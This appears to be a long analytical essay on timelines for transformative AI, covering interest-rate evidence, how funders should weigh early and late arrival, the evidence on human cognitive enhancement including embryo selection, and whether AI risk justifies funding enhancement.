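Investors lose money if they are wrong, while forecasters lose little but reputation, so Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for signs that investors expect transformative AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* argues that such expectations would raise these rates whether the outcome was expected to be good or bad. People who expect to be enormously rich in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead, so in both cases lenders would demand a higher return before they gave up spending money today.

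A standard formula in economics combines the two effects:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

The real interest rate *r* depends on people's impatience (*ρ*), the yearly chance of extinction (*m*) and consumption growth (*g*). Growth is multiplied by *γ*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, growth at 1.5 per cent and *γ* at 1, the rate is 2.5 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 7.5 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year, the threshold that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use for transformative AI, would instead raise it to 31 per cent.

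Investors are uncertain, so the effect on today's bonds would be smaller. Consider a bond that makes one payment at the end of its term. The payment will be worth little or nothing to the bond's owner if AI has by then killed them or made everyone extremely rich. An investor who gives this a probability *p* will pay only 1 − *p* times the usual price, which raises the yearly return. The table shows by how much.

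| Chance of either outcome before the bond pays | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth, which gives some support to the first part of the theory. They also cite evidence that people who feared nuclear war saved less. In January 2023, when the real return on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.6 per cent, they concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction within 30 years.

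By late 2025 that return was about 2.5 per cent. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of one outcome or the other by about 24 percentage points. AI almost certainly does not explain all of it, because governments borrowed heavily in those years and central banks kept short-term rates high. Even after the rise, a return of 2.5 per cent is about what the formula gives for an ordinary economy, so it is hard to reconcile with investors expecting a 50 per cent chance of upheaval within ten years.

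Markets may be wrong. A trader who expects extinction in 2040 profits from betting against bonds only if other investors come to agree before then, so traders have little incentive to correct a mistake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can reply that such a trader could borrow now and spend the money without waiting for anyone to agree. A philanthropist who trusts the early forecasts could likewise borrow cheaply and fund more safety research this year.

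The theory also assumes that savers share in the growth. If AI enriches a few owners and puts other people out of work, those people have a reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down. A cure for ageing could also lower rates, since someone who expects to live for centuries has more years to save for.

Interest rates also respond more to extreme events than to Ord's milestone. Doubling the rate of technological progress might raise growth by only one or two percentage points, at least at first. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but they barely conflict with a median forecast of 2038 for the milestone. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits while higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

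### From a distribution to a plan

Ord warns officials against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever date suits them, on the grounds that experts consider it possible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, which they may not do until it is too late to prepare.

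Planning only for the median date is a subtler error. Kokotajlo forecasts a 28 per cent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next and 37 per cent after that. His median of 2030 falls in the next term, but on his forecast a plan that suits only arrival in that term has a 65 per cent chance of being unsuitable.

The arrival date affects political and industrial conditions as well as the time available. If AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies and the US president will probably be the ones we have now. By 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, and unemployment may have made AI a leading political issue. Ord therefore advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge today. He also advises against statements that will look foolish if nothing dramatic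 happens for a decade.

A better method weights each period by its probability and by the leverage of work done now. A rough calculation by Mia Taylor and MacAskill for Forethought estimates part of that leverage. They point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Taylor estimates that a future without a takeover would achieve 21 per cent of its potential if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 27 per cent if this happens by 2035, and 14 per cent if by 2045. The 2027 estimate is lower than the 2035 one because a few people might seize power, and the 2045 estimate is lower because authoritarian governments would have more influence.

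The example below compares two grants of equal size, one for testing today's models and one for starting a new research field. The risk reductions are invented. Leverage is the risk reduction multiplied by Taylor's percentage.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests: units of risk removed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tests: leverage | 63 | 54 | 14 |
| New field: units of risk removed | 0 | 2 | 5 |
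| New field: leverage | 0 | 54 | 70 |

Ord's forecast gives about a 20 per cent chance of arrival within five years, 30 per cent from then until 2038 and 50 per cent later. With those weights, the two grants are worth:

Tests: 0.2 × 63 + 0.3 × 54 + 0.5 × 14 = 35.8

New field: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 54 + 0.5 × 70 = 51.2

The new field is the better choice, although it has a one-in-five chance of achieving nothing. If the early and late probabilities are swapped, the tests are worth 50.5 and the field 30.2. The two options are worth the same when the chance of early arrival is about 33 per cent and the chance of late arrival is about 37 per cent. A planner who considered only the middle period, where Ord's median lies, would value them equally.

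MacAskill's percentages are three to five times lower than Taylor's but give the same ranking of the grants under Ord's probabilities. Both sets are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor admit that the early future could have looked best if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival, which in this example has a 20 per cent probability but accounts for 35 per cent of the tests' value. A large funder would probably pay for some of both grants, since additional spending on each brings diminishing returns.

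Ord gives examples of slow projects whose benefits compounded. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago AI governance was unfamiliar enough that a researcher, Allan Dafoe, had to explain the idea to Ord, and the field now employs hundreds of people. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, and a fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would include the movements and fields that failed.

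### Whether specialists already lean too far towards early dates

Ord thinks governments, universities and charities do far too little to prepare for early arrival. Among people who already work on AI risk, he worries more about the opposite mistake. They hedge strongly against early arrival, and he suspects some are now betting on it instead. He sees many more appeals for work that would produce results within a year or two than for work that would take ten years.

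Those who favour the early focus have several replies. If AI arrives soon, they already know which companies, officials and kinds of model will matter, so they can aim their work precisely. Early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Their work keeps much of its value if AI comes late, since a researcher who learns to test today's models can test later ones, whereas a field that matures in 2036 can't help if AI arrives in 2029. Some of them also think early arrival is more likely than Ord does. If the chance were even, the tests in the example above would easily be the better choice.

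Forethought partly agrees with each side because its advice depends on what someone can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI arrives within a few years. Money is harder to use well that quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders to concentrate on arrival around 2035. They tentatively suggest focusing on 2045 for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, partly because humanity is more likely to keep control if it has longer to prepare.

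METR's report strengthens the case for the early focus, but how far the field should shift depends on its current mix of work. Ord says he does not know the full portfolio. If four-fifths of the money already goes to projects that should produce results by 2028, the next grant should probably go to a slower project, even if the donor's own median forecast is 2030.

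## Studies of how much human cognition can be enhanced, and how soon

Raising human mental ability from birth is slow. A child conceived in 2027 will be only about ten in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. Other methods act on adults within hours. Most studies report gains in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ predicts success at school and work fairly well, but nobody has measured how many extra discoveries any of these methods produces.

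### Iodine, lead and schooling

The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that the growing brain depends on. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed six randomised trials that gave children aged about 5 to 12 either iodine or a placebo. Each trial had 149 to 310 children and followed them for 4 to 22 months. The results ranged from almost no effect to an implausible 0.88 standard deviations. GiveWell gave most weight to the trials in New Zealand and Albania, which found gains of 0.19 and 0.29 standard deviations. It guessed that iodine adds about four IQ points in children with a mild to moderate deficiency, though nobody knows whether the gain lasts.

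Severe iodine deficiency before birth does much more harm. In an early trial that GiveWell describes, 26 of 406 children in the control group had profound mental and physical disabilities from the deficiency, compared with 7 of 412 children whose mothers had received iodine. Such cases are now very rare.

The evidence on milder deficiency in pregnancy is weaker. *Pre‐pregnancy iodized salt improved children's cognitive development in randomized trial in Ethiopia* (Mohammed, Marquis and colleagues, 2020) compared districts that received iodised salt early with districts that waited for the market to supply it. Infants in the early districts scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on a cognitive test. The paper equates this with four IQ points, but at 15 points per standard deviation it is only 2.6. Most households in both groups already used some iodised salt, so the trial may understate the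 effect of a full supply. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* estimates a larger gain of 7.4 points. The intervention studies behind that estimate had fairly rigorous designs, but their samples were small, some children may have dropped out, and the analyses did not adequately account for other differences between the groups.

Iodised salt costs $0.02 to $0.10 per person a year, or $0.80 to $4 per birth in a population of one million with 25,000 births a year. If half the children would otherwise be deficient and lose four IQ points each, each point saved costs $0.40 to $2. No other method is nearly as cheap, but iodised salt raises IQ only where people lack iodine. By 2012 only 32 countries still counted as deficient, none of them severely.

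Lead damages cognition in early childhood. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies. Children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 6.9 IQ points lower than children with 2.4, after adjustments for home life and the mother's IQ. More than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms. These were observational studies, so some of the gap may have other causes. Removing the lead afterwards does not seem to help, so money has to go into preventing exposure. An American trial gave 780 lead-exposed toddlers either a drug that clears lead from the blood or a placebo. The drug lowered their lead levels but did not improve their later test scores.

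Schooling also raises IQ scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. An extra year of education added about 1.2 IQ points in studies that compared people with similar earlier scores, 2.1 in studies of laws that kept pupils at school for longer, and 5.2 in studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school. The studies of laws are the best guide for a government, since they measure the effect of making reluctant pupils stay. A year of school is expensive, but it has many benefits besides higher IQ. It is unclear whether schooling improves general reasoning or a collection of narrower skills.

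### Drugs, currents and electrodes

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020), Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled trials of stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. Amphetamine had no overall effect. The trials used laboratory tests of memory and attention taken while the drug was active, so converting the gains into IQ points would overstate them.

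Stimulants have worse effects on harder problems. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues asked 40 healthy adults to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit under a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent longer and made more moves, but their choices were less well directed. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. This makes it less likely that giving stimulants to good researchers would speed up research.

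Electrical stimulation has a similar record. Horvath, Forte and Carter found in a 2015 review that single sessions of weak current through the scalp had no reliable effect on healthy people's cognition. Repeated sessions may help older people more. Grover and colleagues (2022) stimulated volunteers aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day over four days, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. The treatment may reverse some age-related decline, but the study does not show that a healthy 30-year-old would benefit.

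Brain implants have restored lost abilities. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. This was a large gain for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would be slower with the implant than without it. Another team recorded activity in the memory centres of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there, and played back patterns associated with successful recall. The patients' memory improved by roughly a third, but many had impaired memories to begin with.

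Bostrom doubted that brain implants would lead to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading-group post on his book, summarises his reasons: surgery is risky, eyes and ears already take in information very quickly, and the brain would still have to process whatever an implant delivered. Enthusiasts can reply only with guesses. The forum post *We have to Upgrade* predicts a useful upgrade in about 15 years, with very large error bars. One commenter who had left a neuroscience doctorate had come to expect it to take 50 to 75 years.

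### AI as an aid to thinking

AI tools require no surgery and cost users little. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), 453 professionals wrote press releases, short reports and similar documents. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time than those without it, and graders rated the quality of their work 18 per cent higher.

Experts may gain less from AI, and they are poor judges of how much they gain. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. METR's 2026 figures for Anthropic imply that AI makes the company's research about 1.7 times as fast, though that estimate is not from a randomised trial.

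Finishing a task faster with AI does not necessarily make a person better at it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils practice problems in mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. Many had just asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints rather than answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam results about the same as with no AI.

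An AI tutor that makes students do the work can teach well. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class on the same material, and in less time. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students immediately afterward, and nobody has shown that years with such a tutor would produce a better scientist.

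Whether the ability belongs to the person or the tool may not matter for research done this year, but it matters to anyone who wants people to be able to check what AI systems produce. A reviewer who has never learned to do the work can't check it well.

### The arithmetic of choosing an embryo

Embryo selection could give the next generation higher ability before birth. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) typically yields about five viable embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Its expected advantage over a randomly chosen embryo is:

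gain = *M*(*n*) × *s*

*M*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The other term, *s*, is the spread of predicted IQ among sibling embryos:

*s* = 15 × *r*/√2

Here *r* measures how closely the score tracks IQ, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The √2 is there because only about half of the genetic variation in a population is between siblings. Parents choosing among their own embryos cannot use the rest, which is between families.

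Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took *s* to be 7.5 points, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). The best of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. That spread requires an *r* of about 0.71, meaning a score that explains half the variation in IQ, and no such score existed. Shulman and Bostrom were asking what might become possible over 50 years, and even so expected simple selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects.

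A test with a real polygenic score gave a much smaller figure. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, simulated the embryos of 500 couples made by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men. The score explained 4.3 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability, so *r* was 0.21 and *s* about 2.2 points. The best of five embryos gained about 2.5 points and the best of ten about 3. The two papers' calculations are therefore consistent, and nearly all of the difference between their results comes from the accuracy of the predictor.

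### What the predictors can do in 2026

The predictors have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a score that explains 16.4 per cent of the variation on a short reasoning test. It also compares 4,642 pairs of siblings, which is the right comparison for embryo selection. Within families, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a test result 0.355 standard deviations higher. The test has only 13 questions and is noisy, and correcting for this raises the estimated effect on underlying ability to about 0.45 standard deviations. The formula then gives these expected gains in IQ points.

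| Predictor | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 2026 score, uncorrected | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 2026 score, corrected for test noise | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

A sceptical geneticist's post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives six points from ten embryos as the most that any score of this kind could achieve. The uncorrected 2026 figure is already close to that limit and the corrected one exceeds it, so the dispute is partly about how to treat a noisy test. Correcting for noise is reasonable, since parents care about the child's ability rather than a score on one short test, but the size of the correction depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

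Outsiders cannot fully check the new score, because its developers sell it and kept the method secret. It also works less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. Its effect was 66 per cent as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and 59 per cent as large among East Asian Americans. These reductions would cut the uncorrected gain from ten embryos to between three and four points.

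All the gains in the table are predictions. Nobody has published a trial that compares the adult IQs of selected and unselected children, and the first child born after polygenic screening is only six, having been born in mid-2020 according to Gwern Branwen's cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. The nearest evidence comes from adult siblings. In the large families that Karavani and colleagues studied, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of cases, even though scores for height are much more accurate than scores for IQ.

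Much of the gain is also lost during IVF, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using 2016 predictors and the records of two groups of IVF patients, Branwen estimated realistic gains of 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points. If the same losses apply today, the new score would add about one point. Younger couples with more embryos would gain more. For people already having IVF, Branwen put the extra cost at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo. For five embryos that is $2,500, or very roughly $4,000 to $6,000 per IQ point at the 2016 gains. An IQ point gained through iodised salt costs thousands of times less.

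Even a small average gain in IQ can substantially increase the number of people with very high scores. About 100,000 children a year are born through IVF in the United States, and normally about 135 of them would have an IQ above 145. An average gain of one point would raise that number to about 170, and a gain of 4.4 points to about 340. This assumes that the scores keep their bell shape and that the predictor works as well for exceptional people as for ordinary ones, which nobody has shown.

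Selecting for higher IQ may have side effects. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by one of the teams behind the 2019 study, warns that genes linked to higher IQ are also linked to anorexia and autism. The 2026 study found no such link with autistic symptoms in American children, but selected children could still face risks that no one has thought to measure.

*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that professional societies have warned that the screening is not ready for clinics. Companies are selling it anyway. Live Science (2026) reports that the United States has no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and that little compels companies to reveal the studies behind their claims.

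### Eggs from stem cells, repeated selection and editing

Choosing among five embryos could not achieve very much, even with a perfect predictor. Researchers might overcome this limit by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells and the stem cells into eggs, which would let a couple choose among hundreds of embryos. But the expected gain rises slowly with the number of embryos, and going from ten to 100 increases it by only about 60 per cent.

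Repeating the selection would produce far larger gains. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make another set of embryos, and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, at the uncorrected 2026 accuracy, would gain a total of 29 points in two and a half years if every round gained as much as the first. Later rounds would gain less, because selection reduces the genetic variation among the embryos. The scores also become less reliable as the embryos become genetically less similar to the people whose data researchers used to develop them.

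The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making working eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers in Japan did this in mice in 2016 and bred healthy pups from the eggs. Human cells take much longer to mature, and they have to halve their chromosomes correctly and reset the chemical marks that control which genes are active. In 2025 a team in Oregon instead moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs grew for roughly six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it would not increase the number of eggs to choose from.

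Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA, and the child can pass the changes on. A scientist in China announced the first edited babies in 2018, after trying to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence is a much harder target because each variant has such a small effect. In *Embryo editing*, Branwen took one of the largest effects then known, about half an IQ point, and noted that several such edits could be added together. At half a point each, 12 successful edits would match the gain from choosing among ten embryos with the 2026 score. This assumes that each variant causes the difference, when it may only sit near the one that does, and that the editing does no damage elsewhere. Large early estimates of a variant's effect also usually shrink in bigger studies.

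### How long a child takes to become a researcher

None of these techniques shortens childhood, so they would take at least two decades to affect research, and more typically 25 to 30 years. A child selected as an embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048, and few people make a serious contribution to research before that age. Most scientists finish a doctorate in their late twenties, which for this child would be around 2055. The delay is the same for a baby whose mother gets enough iodine in 2027, but a teenager who stays at school longer could be doing research within ten years.

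The more powerful techniques have to start later. Branwen guessed that iterated selection was more than ten years away. If clinics could offer it in 2037, the first children would reach 20 in about 2058, and cautious parents might wait to see how those children turned out. Even simple selection will take years to assess, because the children born after screening so far are too young to show what they will be like as adults.

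## Whether AI risk is a reason to fund human enhancement

Genetic enhancement would probably come too late to affect research before Ord's median date for transformative AI. Some of the people most worried about AI nevertheless want donors to spend far more on enhancement. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who turned from AI alignment to promoting reprogenetics.

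### A use for a pause

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the alignment problem can be solved, but that people of present ability are nowhere near solving it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers with alchemists, who felt sure they could make gold and had no reliable way to tell that they were wrong. The alchemists' mistakes did little harm, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone, so its builders would have to be right the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein could manage this, because Einstein worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, from very little evidence.

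Some proponents of funding human enhancement argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem for us would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 do not refute this, because computers could check those proofs, and no comparable check exists for a claim that a new AI system has the right aims. Enhanced people would at least keep human brains and motives.

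Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhanced people to win a race against AI companies. The researchers would need years or decades, so the companies would have to stop first. Yudkowsky and Soares regard enhancement as the most promising of several things to try during a shutdown, but are very unsure that it would work. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen also puts a pause first, but adds that people will still need an "out", a lasting way to escape the danger, because a pause alone only postpones it.

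Few people work on speeding up human enhancement. Benson-Tilsen asks whether a newcomer would rather be the 3,000th person in AI safety or the third in enhancement. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the third person adds 1,000 times as much to the chance of success as the 3,000th. Enhancement could then be the better choice even if success there were worth only a hundredth as much as success in AI safety. The head counts are illustrative, but Yudkowsky and Soares also report little direct discussion of the technical challenge of enhancement in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to funders and scientists. Funders have begun to take an interest. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, invited applications to a grant round he was advising.

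### What ten years are worth

Suppose enhanced people would find a way to prevent an AI catastrophe 50 years from now, and extra money would bring that forward to year 40. The money makes a difference only if AI arrives between those dates. If the yearly hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of that is:

(1 − *h*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>

| Yearly hazard | No AI by year 40 | No AI by year 50 | Risk removed |
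|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

Benson-Tilsen uses the 5 and 10 per cent rows to argue that enhancement is worth funding even for people who expect AI soon. At 10 per cent, AI has an even chance of arriving within seven years, yet the faster programme still reduces the risk by one percentage point. At 20 per cent, the programme barely reduces the risk.

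In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen treats the date of success as uncertain. Once a method of enhancement exists, nothing useful happens for 20 years, and then the enhanced researchers work through ten successive stages averaging two years each. With a 5 per cent hazard, having the method in five years instead of ten lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in ten years instead of 20 lowers it by 3.2. But in this model, even if the method exists in five years, the researchers have only about a one-in-ten chance of finishing before AI arrives.

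All these results assume that AI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives before the solution, and that the enhanced researchers always find the solution eventually. Benson-Tilsen tells readers to scale the results down for both assumptions. The first correction can be very large. Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and ordinary safety research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. An AI that arrived in year 45 would have a 5 per cent chance of causing one. With a 5 per cent hazard of arrival, the gain from the faster programme falls from 5.2 points to about 0.26. If the enhanced researchers also have only a one-in-four chance of success, the gain falls further, to about 0.06.

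On those assumptions, ordinary safety work looks better than speeding up enhancement. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending removes at least a hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The total risk in this example is about 25 per cent, so that is a quarter of a percentage point, or four times the gain from speeding up enhancement by ten years. Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that ordinary research achieves almost nothing should reverse that ranking. The choice depends mainly on whether unenhanced people can make progress on alignment.

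The assumption of a constant hazard matters less. On Ord's forecast, in which the hazard falls after 2038, the faster programme removes about 5 points before the other corrections, nearly the same as with a steady 5 per cent hazard. The programme's value depends more on how likely the donor thinks late arrival is. If the hazard is 2 per cent a year after the first 20 years, a donor who sees a 40 per cent chance of arrival within those 20 years should value the programme six times as highly as one who sees a 90 per cent chance.

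A pause changes the answer much more. Suppose governments hold the hazard at zero for 30 years and it then returns to 10 per cent a year. On Benson-Tilsen's original assumptions, bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 then reduces risk by 23 percentage points instead of one. If a donor gives such a pause only a one-in-ten chance, the faster programme reduces risk by about 3 points in expectation, and nearly three-quarters of that reduction comes from the case where the pause happens. Extending the pause by ten years would reduce risk by the same 23 points as speeding up the programme by ten years, so a donor can compare the two by cost.

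### Children who would grow up too late

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years. Reprogenetics may need far longer than that. A commenter on his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) expected cautious societies to wait for one lightly modified generation to grow up before allowing larger changes in the next, which would take about 50 years. Even if $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within five to ten years, as someone guessed in reply, the children would still have to grow up.

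One of Benson-Tilsen's answers is that people choose their work individually. Each may be right that AI safety matters more than enhancement, but if they all act on that belief, almost nobody works on enhancement. This is a good reason for a large funder to look at the whole field before making its next grant, but it does not strengthen the case for a programme that would finish after AI arrives.

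He also doubts that anyone should be confident of an early date. He thinks AI systems get most of their ability from the vast record of human work they learn from, and are still much worse than people at forming new concepts. The proofs of autumn 2026 are evidence against this, because models solved problems that no human had solved. But Epoch AI found that two models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which gives his view some support.

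Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a large enough project to do it. Without such a project, he doubts that adult enhancement would be faster than reprogenetics. Researchers can learn which genes matter by studying living people, but nobody has comparable data on changing an adult brain. Researchers would have to try one method after another, waiting months or years for each result, on brains that have lost much of their early flexibility. These obstacles are a fair reason to prefer reprogenetics to brain surgery, but both could still be too slow to help with AI risk.

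The prospect of enhancement might also reduce AI risk before any enhanced child grows up. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if they expected millions of brilliant humans to cure cancer and ageing, though he presumes the effect would be small. The prospect could also backfire, because AI companies might hurry if they feared enhanced people would replace them.

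### Faster progress on both sides

People with enhanced cognition could make AI safer, but they could also build it sooner. Bostrom examined this problem in *Superintelligence*, where he argued for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce risk. Speeding up all technologies equally would only make them all arrive sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his argument, treats enhancement as both kinds of technology, because it is a possible route to superintelligence and a way to prepare for it.

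Some risks, such as asteroid impacts and nuclear war, grow the longer humanity is exposed to them, and faster progress could shorten that exposure. The risk from superintelligence may come mostly from the single step of creating it, and would then depend on how well people have prepared. If enhancement brings that step ten years closer only because people think faster, they may have done just as much thinking before they take it.

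Bostrom gave two reasons to expect cognitively enhanced societies to have done more work on controlling superintelligence by the time they could build it. He thought that control depended especially on exceptional insight, whereas building superintelligence depended more on trial and error. Enhanced societies would also be more likely to see why control mattered. He tentatively concluded that enhancement was desirable. However, it would be harmful if people mainly needed time to learn from experience. This might be the case if a future weapon gave every war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, because cleverer people would get the weapon sooner and have fewer years beforehand to learn how to avoid war.

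Bostrom's first reason is weaker now because much current safety research consists of experiments on existing AI systems, which require computers and time as well as insight. In his 2026 model, he also assumes that safety improves fastest once researchers can study the system they are about to launch.

Benson-Tilsen lists many ways enhancement might increase the danger from AI, although he does not believe all of them. He separates large training runs from more speculative research on how minds work. Enhancement would probably speed up the speculative research most, because that research depends on difficult ideas. It is also the hardest to regulate, because people can do it on ordinary computers. Companies would recruit many of the most capable people for the large training runs. Meanwhile, laws might not come much faster, because officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate.

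He also suspects that enhancement would help alignment less than it would help AI development. Many people can test different ways to make an AI more capable in parallel, whereas progress on alignment often has to come one idea after another and needs patience and good judgement as well as a high IQ. Making many people slightly smarter would therefore help AI development more than alignment, which would benefit mainly from a few extraordinary people. Today's embryo selection offers an average gain of a few IQ points at most. If he is right, such modest enhancement could increase the risk even if very strong enhancement would reduce it.

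An example with invented figures shows how much acceleration the plan can survive. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent yearly hazard and ordinary people would solve alignment in year 60. The chance that they finish in time is 30 per cent. Now suppose that enhanced people start work in year 25 and solve alignment in year 40, but that they also make AI arrive sooner. The plan improves the odds only if the yearly hazard after year 25 stays below about 4.6 per cent. If they take until year 50, it must stay below 2.8 per cent. (In Benson-Tilsen's original calculation enhancement could never make things worse, because he assumed that catastrophe was certain without it.)

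His main reply is a reversal test. If more intelligence would increase the risk, less intelligence should reduce it, unless the present level happens to be best, which he finds implausible. The test is useful but not decisive because, as he acknowledges, laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a large change in either direction could disrupt them.

He also expects cleverer AI researchers to understand the danger better, and points out that most leaders of the field do not want everyone to die. A commenter objected that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, which suggests that intelligence does little to improve strategic judgement. This is a reason to doubt that higher IQs alone would make AI companies stop, though it doesn't show what people far above that level would do.

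### Ability without better motives

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it worked perfectly. Scientific progress gives ever smaller groups the power to kill millions, and enhancement would speed it up. In a large population, a few people will want to use that power. Suppose each person with the means to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is then 0.1 per cent if 1,000 people have the means and 63 per cent if a million do.

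Persson and Savulescu concluded that scientific progress makes things worse in one respect until people find effective ways to improve human motives, by drugs or genetic changes if education is not enough. They admitted that no such method was likely soon. Their argument relies on the claim that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day, but few ever have the chance to save as many. A living body also depends on many conditions, and removing one is enough to end a life.

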